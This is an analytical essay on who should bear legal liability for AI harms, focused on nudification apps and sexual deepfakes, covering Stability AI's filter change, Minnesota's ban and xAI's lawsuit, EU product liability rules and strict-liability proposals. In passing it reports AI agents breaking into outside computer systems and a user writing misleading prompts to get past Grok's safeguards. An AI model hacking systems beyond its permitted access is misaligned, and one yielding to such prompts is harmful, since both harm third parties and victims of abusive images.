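Sharkey is less willing to excuse the original developer. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn when its ship equipment becomes dangerous after others add asbestos parts. By analogy, she suggests, an image developer might have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that people are retraining its model on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is limited because *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that required a further part to work, whereas an image model works without abusive training. A warning also would not deter someone who downloaded the model to make such images.

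#### What Stability AI changed

The plaintiffs say Stability AI gave up safety for popularity when it loosened a filter on its training data before releasing Stable Diffusion 2.1. For version 2, released in November 2022, the company had used an automated classifier to find sexual pictures in the data, and excluded any with an "unsafe" score of 10% or more. After users objected, it raised the cutoff to 98% for most of the extra training for version 2.1, explaining that the earlier filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. The company insists that safety is a top priority.

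Stability AI had already released Version 2 with a stricter filter, which is good evidence that one was possible. The company can reply that the filter made the model worse, and it is plausible that it removed harmless pictures. Users also blamed filtering when Stable Diffusion 3 drew badly distorted bodies in 2024. But wanting to recover pictures of people on beaches doesn't obviously justify moving the cutoff to 98%. The classifier's scores may not have been accurate probabilities, so a court would want to know what the company would have kept and lost at settings in between.

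Causation may be harder to prove. Copies of version 1 stayed in circulation, so a "nudify" app could have used one regardless of what Stability AI did with later versions. The plaintiffs may need to identify which version produced each image. Negligence depends on what the company knew or should have discovered when it trained the early models. Their training data allegedly included child sexual abuse material, but it was not until December 2023 that Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train them.

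#### What liability could cost

A cost comparison should include the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how it works, and a small business can adapt it without paying for each request. The developer collects no fee from most of these users, so it has no revenue from them to cover a large judgment.

Suppliers sometimes withdraw under this kind of pressure. DuPont sold about 5 cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant in a series that later failed. The implant maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost every case but spent millions of dollars on lawyers, and several suppliers stopped selling materials for implants. Congress gave such suppliers special protection in 1998. An AI developer could react similarly by keeping its next model private or leaving publication to a company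 in a country where victims are unlikely to sue.

These drawbacks are a strong reason not to hold a developer liable merely because a stranger can retrain its model, but a much weaker reason to excuse it from precautions that leave the model's legitimate uses largely intact. The clearest example of such a precaution is finding and removing known abuse images from the training data, which takes nothing away from honest users.

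### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A legislature can also impose a specific duty on the supplier, as Minnesota did in May 2026, so that courts don't have to debate what counts as reasonable care. Three women who testified for the bill had discovered that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them. One of them said he had done the same to more than 80 others.

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. The law defines this as making an image that shows an intimate part the original didn't show and is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the part belongs to an identifiable individual. It also bans advertising such services. A supplier can break the law without knowing about the picture or intending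 any harm.

The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If the law covered only 20 of the licensed app's 20,000 unlawful images each month, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. The developer could be liable as well as the app's operator, because the developer's servers alter the pictures on users' behalf.

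The law exempts tools that need the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual technological or artistic judgment. Photoshop should qualify. The downloaded model might too, because the stranger had to retrain it. An open-weight model that undresses people in photos as soon as someone installs it probably would not.

#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it violates the First Amendment. The company says the definition of intimate parts is broad enough to include pictures of shirtless men and swimwear. As an example of satire at risk, it offered an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. It also objects that a company can owe penalties even if it forbids nudification and enforces the ban.

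Minnesota answers that satire is safe because nobody would take it for a real picture, and that people can still make similar pictures with ordinary editing software. The first point is only partly reassuring, because viewers may believe that a convincing picture shows a politician's actual body even if they know he doesn't wrestle. The state makes a stronger case for regulating the tool. More than half of victims don't know who made their images, according to testimony cited in its brief, and laws against sharing such images apply only after somebody has made them.

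One of Minnesota's arguments could later work against the state. To show that the law regulates conduct and not speech, its lawyers say that Grok Imagine merely helps users create their own content. That is close to what xAI would need to prove to claim immunity under Section 230, and the Minnesota law expressly leaves that immunity in place.

Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification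 app law over xAI objection*, the company had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines.

The state could enforce the law for only about two months. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put it on hold while xAI pursues its case, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges doubt the law's constitutionality. The law was still on hold as of the latest reports.

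### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to include software. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 still governs older ones. An older AI model can come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. The victim doesn't have to prove fault, but she must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A court can presume the defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The supplier of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer that chose to integrate it.

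A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the harm. That rule should help someone injured by a criminal user, if she can show that the product was defective. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, but under the directive's preamble this includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable" in the circumstances, such as a worker's lapse of concentration. A judge might decide that making sexual images of a classmate goes well beyond such misuse.

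Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. A company that retrains an open-weight model and sells it as a "nudify" app would therefore count as one. A person who alters a model and uses it only at home would not, though his victim can still sue him under ordinary law. The original developer has a defence if it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model.

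Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is therefore unlikely to be liable, but a company that charges businesses for a licence is acting commercially. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is responsible for any defect in it.

Victims of sexual deepfakes may gain less from the directive than people with physical injuries. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but a violation of privacy is not enough by itself. A girl who develops depression after finding the images might have a claim, while one who is humiliated but not ill would have to rely on another law.

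## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and user

If someone uses an app to alter a girl's photograph, she may have claims against that user, the company that runs the app and the developer of the model. She can recover her loss only once, so the law must set how much each of them pays. The division matters most when one of them has no money, which is common for users and small app companies.

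### How courts split a loss

Suppose a jury awards her $100,000, with $10,000 for therapy and $90,000 for distress. It finds the user 60% responsible, the app company 25% and the developer 15%. The user and the app company have no money, so only the developer can pay.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the whole award, and she can collect it from whichever one has money. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share. American states use both rules and several mixtures of them. In California, for example, negligent defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, but each owes only its own share of the damages for distress. The Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends making a defendant that carelessly failed to protect someone from a deliberate wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

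| Rule | The developer pays | The victim goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| The Restatement's rule for deliberate wrongs | At least $75,000 | Up to $25,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $23,500 | $76,500 |
| Proportionate liability | $15,000 | $85,000 |

California's rule is hard on victims of sexual deepfakes because most of their loss is distress. They might recover more through a strict product liability claim, since the state's courts have generally kept the companies in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly liable. The EU's new product liability directive also imposes joint and several liability when more than one company is liable.

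If the other defendants are insolvent, either the developer or the victim must bear their share of the loss. The victim did nothing wrong, which is a reason to make the developer pay everything. This can seem unfair when the developer has only 15% of the blame, but that percentage only compares it with the other defendants. The argument for full liability is stronger when the user acted deliberately. A jury will nearly always blame him most, so under a proportionate rule the company that should have stopped him would owe very little.

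A defendant that pays more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. In this example the developer could claim $60,000 from the user and $25,000 from the app company, though neither can pay. A developer that expects to have to pay the others' shares has a reason to check whether its customers have money or insurance before it supplies them.

### Moving the cost by contract

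Companies can also agree in advance, in an indemnity clause, that one of them will cover another's legal costs and damages. The clause affects who ends up paying but doesn't reduce what the victim can claim.

xAI is trying to enforce such a clause against a user. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to a CNN report by Maruf, xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' knowledge. It says he opened several accounts and wrote misleading prompts to get past Grok's safeguards. The complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports.

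xAI wants unspecified damages and a permanent injunction, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. It also argues that the indemnity clause obliges Harwood to cover the cost of lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) objects that the company is suing a man for using its tool in a way it had made possible, after Musk himself had publicly enjoyed Grok's bikini pictures.

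If the allegations are true, Harwood is the person most to blame, and it is reasonable to make him pay. But few individuals could cover several victims' claims as well as a large company's legal fees. The victims may also want to sue him, and any money xAI collects from him would no longer be available to them.

The clause also may not protect xAI if victims prove that it was negligent. Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the contract states it specifically and conspicuously. If Texas law applies, general wording about a user's misuse may not meet that standard.

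A company also has to prove that the user accepted its terms. In the separate class action over Grok's images on X, xAI says that three plaintiffs twice clicked a "Got it" button on a notice of new terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, KQED reports. This dispute is over where the plaintiffs must sue, but a user could make the same argument against an indemnity clause.

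Some developers offer indemnities to their customers instead. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generated. Such a promise encourages people to use the product and gives the developer a reason to prevent infringement, because it will bear the cost.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should usually place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, regardless of who is most to blame. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

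The user in the licensed app case could prevent the harm at no cost by not asking for the picture. But he may be anonymous or have no money, so the threat of damages may not influence him. It is therefore more useful to place the loss on a party that will respond to liability. A developer can often build one filter that covers every app using its model, while each app company would have to build its own. An app company may still be able to prevent the harm at lower cost when the right precaution depends on its customers. For instance, a company that serves hospitals can check that its users are doctors.

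In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell described the main difficulty with making a small company pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes will act as if the harm were no larger than its assets. It will therefore take too few precautions and do too much of the dangerous activity.

In the licensed app case, the unlawful images do $10 million of harm a month. Suppose the app company has assets of $200,000, and a filter that would prevent 90% of the harm costs $300,000 a month, much more than in the earlier example. The filter is worth buying, since it would prevent $9 million of harm a month.

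If only the app company is liable, it pays at most $200,000, and 98% of the loss is uncompensated. It also has no financial reason to buy the filter, because the remaining $1 million of harm would still be more than it could pay, and it would lose its $200,000 either way. Under strict liability, even a free filter would save the company money only if it stopped more than 98% of the harm.

Negligence can work better for a company like this, because the company owes nothing if it takes reasonable care. If the filter cost $10,000 a month, as in the earlier example, the app company would buy it to avoid losing $200,000. If the filter cost $300,000, the company would not buy it, even under a negligence rule.

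Now suppose the developer has to cover whatever the app company can't. Without the filter, the developer pays $9.8 million. If it buys the filter, it pays $1.1 million ($300,000 for the filter and $800,000 to victims), saving $8.7 million.

The developer doesn't need to bear the whole loss to have this incentive. Since the filter prevents $9 million of harm for $300,000, it would be worth building even if the developer owed only 4% of each victim's loss. So a proportionate rule could be enough to get the filter built, while leaving most of each victim's loss uncompensated.

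Liability would not lead every developer to buy the filter:

- A start-up with less than $1.1 million would lose everything with or without the filter, so it has the same problem as the app company.
- If only one victim in 20 claims, the total claims fall to $500,000 a month. The app company pays $200,000 and the developer $300,000. The filter would then save the developer exactly what it costs, and if fewer victims claimed it would not be worth buying.
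- The developer of the downloaded model can't add a filter to a copy that is already on the stranger's computer.

The developer also has a cheaper option, which is to close the app's account. At the profit of 2 cents an image assumed earlier, the account is worth only $40,000 a month to the developer. Closing it would stop the unlawful images, but also 1.98 million lawful ones. If those are worth $2 each to customers, customers would lose nearly $4 million a month. The filter would leave about $1.3 million in total costs, including the remaining harm and the lawful images it blocks. The developer would still prefer to close the account, because its customers would bear most of the loss.

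#### When to use a gatekeeper

A developer in this position is what the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called a gatekeeper, a party that can stop someone else's wrong by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and banks often have this role. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman argued for making gatekeepers liable only under four conditions:

1. Practical penalties can't deter the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The gatekeeper doesn't already have enough reason of its own to stop them.
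3. It can stop them reliably, even if they look for another supplier.
4. The law can get it to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.

The developer in the licensed app case meets the first two conditions, and probably the fourth if a working filter exists. The third is doubtful because users the filter blocks may download an open-weight model instead. If half of them did so and made just as many images, the filter would prevent $4.5 million of harm a month instead of $9 million, but it would still be well worth $300,000. Many casual users probably wouldn't switch, because it takes some skill and effort.

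### When the operator should pay

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), economists at the University of Barcelona and Johns Hopkins, studied when the party using an AI system should be liable instead. Their paper, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, mathematically models an "operator", a professional such as a doctor or an engineer who uses AI to decide whether to do something risky.

The risky choice benefits the operator but may cause greater harm to other people, and the AI recommends for or against it. The AI is always right when it is reliable, but only half the time when it is unreliable and hallucinating. The operator can pay a fee to check the answer, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the AI reliable more often, but customers can't see how much it has spent. Both the operator and the developer can pay for any harm in full.

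Each way of placing liability has a drawback. If the operator is liable, he checks the AI exactly as much as he should, since he pays for all the harm. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may stop checking.

De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it leads the operator to check the AI and the checking is worth its cost. As the basic technology improves, checking becomes less useful and developer liability becomes the better rule. With their illustrative numbers, operator liability works best when the basic technology is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. Below that range, nobody uses the AI under operator liability, and above it, developer liability is better.

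The case for operator liability would be much stronger if customers could see how accurate a system was. They would pay more for a more accurate system, so the developer would invest in accuracy even without being liable. In the model, operator liability then produces the ideal result. Public accuracy tests could therefore make it safer to place liability on professional users.

Operator liability works less well when checking is expensive or misses most errors, and it depends on the operator being able to pay. With the same illustrative numbers, an operator who could pay only 2% of the harm, like the app company with $200,000, would not check at all. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either party couldn't pay, and that regulation in advance might then be necessary. They cite a 2005 study by the economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which found that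 it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay what a product's users can't.

The model covers mistakes that the operator wants to avoid. A doctor wants to catch a wrong diagnosis, but the customers of a "nudify" app are asking for the pictures that do the harm. So the model supports making hospitals and engineering firms check AI output, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

### Strict liability for developers

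Support for making AI developers strictly liable grew in 2026 after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares the idea to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must compensate anyone it hurts, however careful the owner was.

The main attraction of strict liability, as with vicarious liability, is that victims wouldn't have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done. A developer would also have to take into account the harm that remains after every sensible precaution. If that harm cost more than people would pay for the service, the developer would withdraw it.

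An AI disaster could cost more than any company owns, so the threat of damages afterwards would be too weak to deter developers. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who also favours strict liability, proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the extreme risk while they still had the money. A court would have to estimate how close an accident had come to a disaster, and its estimate might not be much better than a guess.

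#### The cost to lawful uses

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. One reason is that society gets many benefits from these models that their developers don't collect as revenue. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit, so it might withdraw services that do more good than harm.

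The licensed app shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer supplies ten similar apps and one $300,000 filter covers them all. If a court accepts the filter as reasonable care, the developer keeps about $90,000 of its $400,000 monthly profit, and all ten apps can keep running. Under strict liability, it would still face $10 million a month in claims for the images the filter missed, so it would have to close the accounts or charge about 50 cents more for each image, ten times the current price.

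A supporter of strict liability can reply that customers who value a lawful picture at $2 should be willing to pay 55 cents for it, and that the price ought to include the harm. This reply is good if every supplier faces the same rule, but weaker if customers can switch to a foreign developer or a free open-weight model. Strict liability would also add to the pressure on developers to stop publishing free models.

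Holding developers liable could also hurt small app companies. A developer may drop customers that cost too much to check, or demand insurance that only a large company can afford. Kahn also warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer has to pay for an app's mistakes anyway, it may prefer to run the app itself and keep all the profit.

#### Why developers might stop looking for risks

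Ramakrishnan also argues that, under negligence as well as strict liability, a developer that investigates a new danger produces evidence that victims can later use against it. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from investigating risks and telling the public about them. This is a serious problem because outsiders depend on these companies to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to work alongside regulation before harm occurs, with the government or neutral experts making sure that developers look for dangers and reduce them.

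Publishing a model's faults can increase a developer's exposure to liability, much as supervising customers can. This problem may be somewhat less severe under strict liability than under negligence. A report that a model can undress people in photographs would help a victim prove negligence, because it shows what the developer knew. A strictly liable developer would have to pay whether it knew or not, and it could owe less if it found the fault early. But the report could still help victims prove that the model contributed to their injuries, or persuade a jury to add punitive damages. So strict liability gives a developer more reason to investigate privately, but not necessarily to publish what it finds.

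#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill about AI agents that hack into computers. Hawley promoted the bill at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, arguing that an AI agent is a product and that people who recklessly make one should answer for the damage if it crashes a hospital's emergency room.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes three main provisions:

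- The operator of an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- The developer would face both if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and the attorneys general of the states could take action against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

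These rules are based on fault, not strict liability. The standard for developers is less certain. 葉's summary describes something close to negligence, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless design", which is harder to prove than negligence. The difference matters because the bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

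Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing hacking laws could have limited use because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Several Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China.

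Roll Call called the legislation "upcoming" when it reported on the hearing. Hawley's office formally announced the bill on 1 October in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it. The bill remains a proposal, and it wouldn't help the girls in the Tennessee case because it covers only hacking.

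Two other proposals are broader. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would let the federal government, states and private plaintiffs sue developers under product liability law. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified an AI system or intentionally misused it. An app company that merely failed to stop its users might therefore escape liability, leaving the developer to pay. The bill also addresses unconscionable contract terms that limit liability. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

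### Insurance, funds and safe harbours

A liability rule can't compensate victims if the defendants are bankrupt. Kahn's newsletter of 13 October reported that Character.AI, the company behind the app in the Garcia case, had filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and victims may receive only part of what it owes them. Governments could add three kinds of measure to address these gaps in compensation or to soften the effects of liability on developers.

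| Measure | What the victim receives | Effect on precautions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Damages, up to the limit of the policy | Good if the insurer charges less for safer systems | Insurers may be unable to price the risk |
| A compensation fund | A payment without a lawsuit | Little, if every developer pays the same | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
| A safe harbour tied to audits | Less than before, or nothing, from a developer that passes | Good if the audit is demanding | A weak audit protects an unsafe system |

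Compulsory insurance is the most direct way to deal with the judgment-proof problem. If the app company had to insure against all the harm, an insurer would charge it at least $10 million a month without the filter and at least $1 million with it. The app company would have a strong reason to buy the filter, although it would still have to charge its users much more to cover the premium. A developer could also require insurance by contract, even if the law did not.

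But insurance usually excludes harm that the insured person causes deliberately, so it can't cover the user. Insurers also need past claims to set a price, and AI changes too quickly for those claims to be reliable. An insurer that can't tell safe apps from dangerous ones will charge them all the same, which removes the incentive to be careful.

A compensation fund can pay a victim even if nobody knows who made her picture or which model they used. The United States has a similar programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless. A levy of 1 cent per image would raise $10 million from a billion images. This would help the victim of the downloaded model, who has almost nobody else to claim from. It would do little for the candidate in the supporter's video, because money can't reverse an election result.

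The levy would be the same whether or not a developer had a good filter. The fund could correct this by charging safer developers less, or by reclaiming its payments from companies that had been careless. Either method would bring back some of the disputes over fault that a fund is supposed to avoid.

Under a safe harbour tied to audits, a developer that passes an independent inspection receives some protection from lawsuits. Congress created a similar arrangement for anti-terrorism technology in the SAFETY Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and, if it approves, caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance it requires the seller to carry.

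An AI version could answer part of Ramakrishnan's objection if developers had to show the auditor their worst findings and victims couldn't use those findings as proof of fault. A developer would then lose less by investigating. The protection should expire quickly, because a model that passed in January may be easy to misuse by June once people have shared new tricks. It should also apply only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor, because an auditor the developer chose may be reluctant to fail a paying client.

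A safe harbour on its own would shift part of the loss back onto the victims. In the licensed app case, a developer that passed its audit because it had the $300,000 filter might owe nothing for the remaining $1 million of harm a month. A fund could compensate the victims for that $1 million through a levy of a tenth of a cent on each of a billion images, which developers could afford far more easily than an extra 50 cents.
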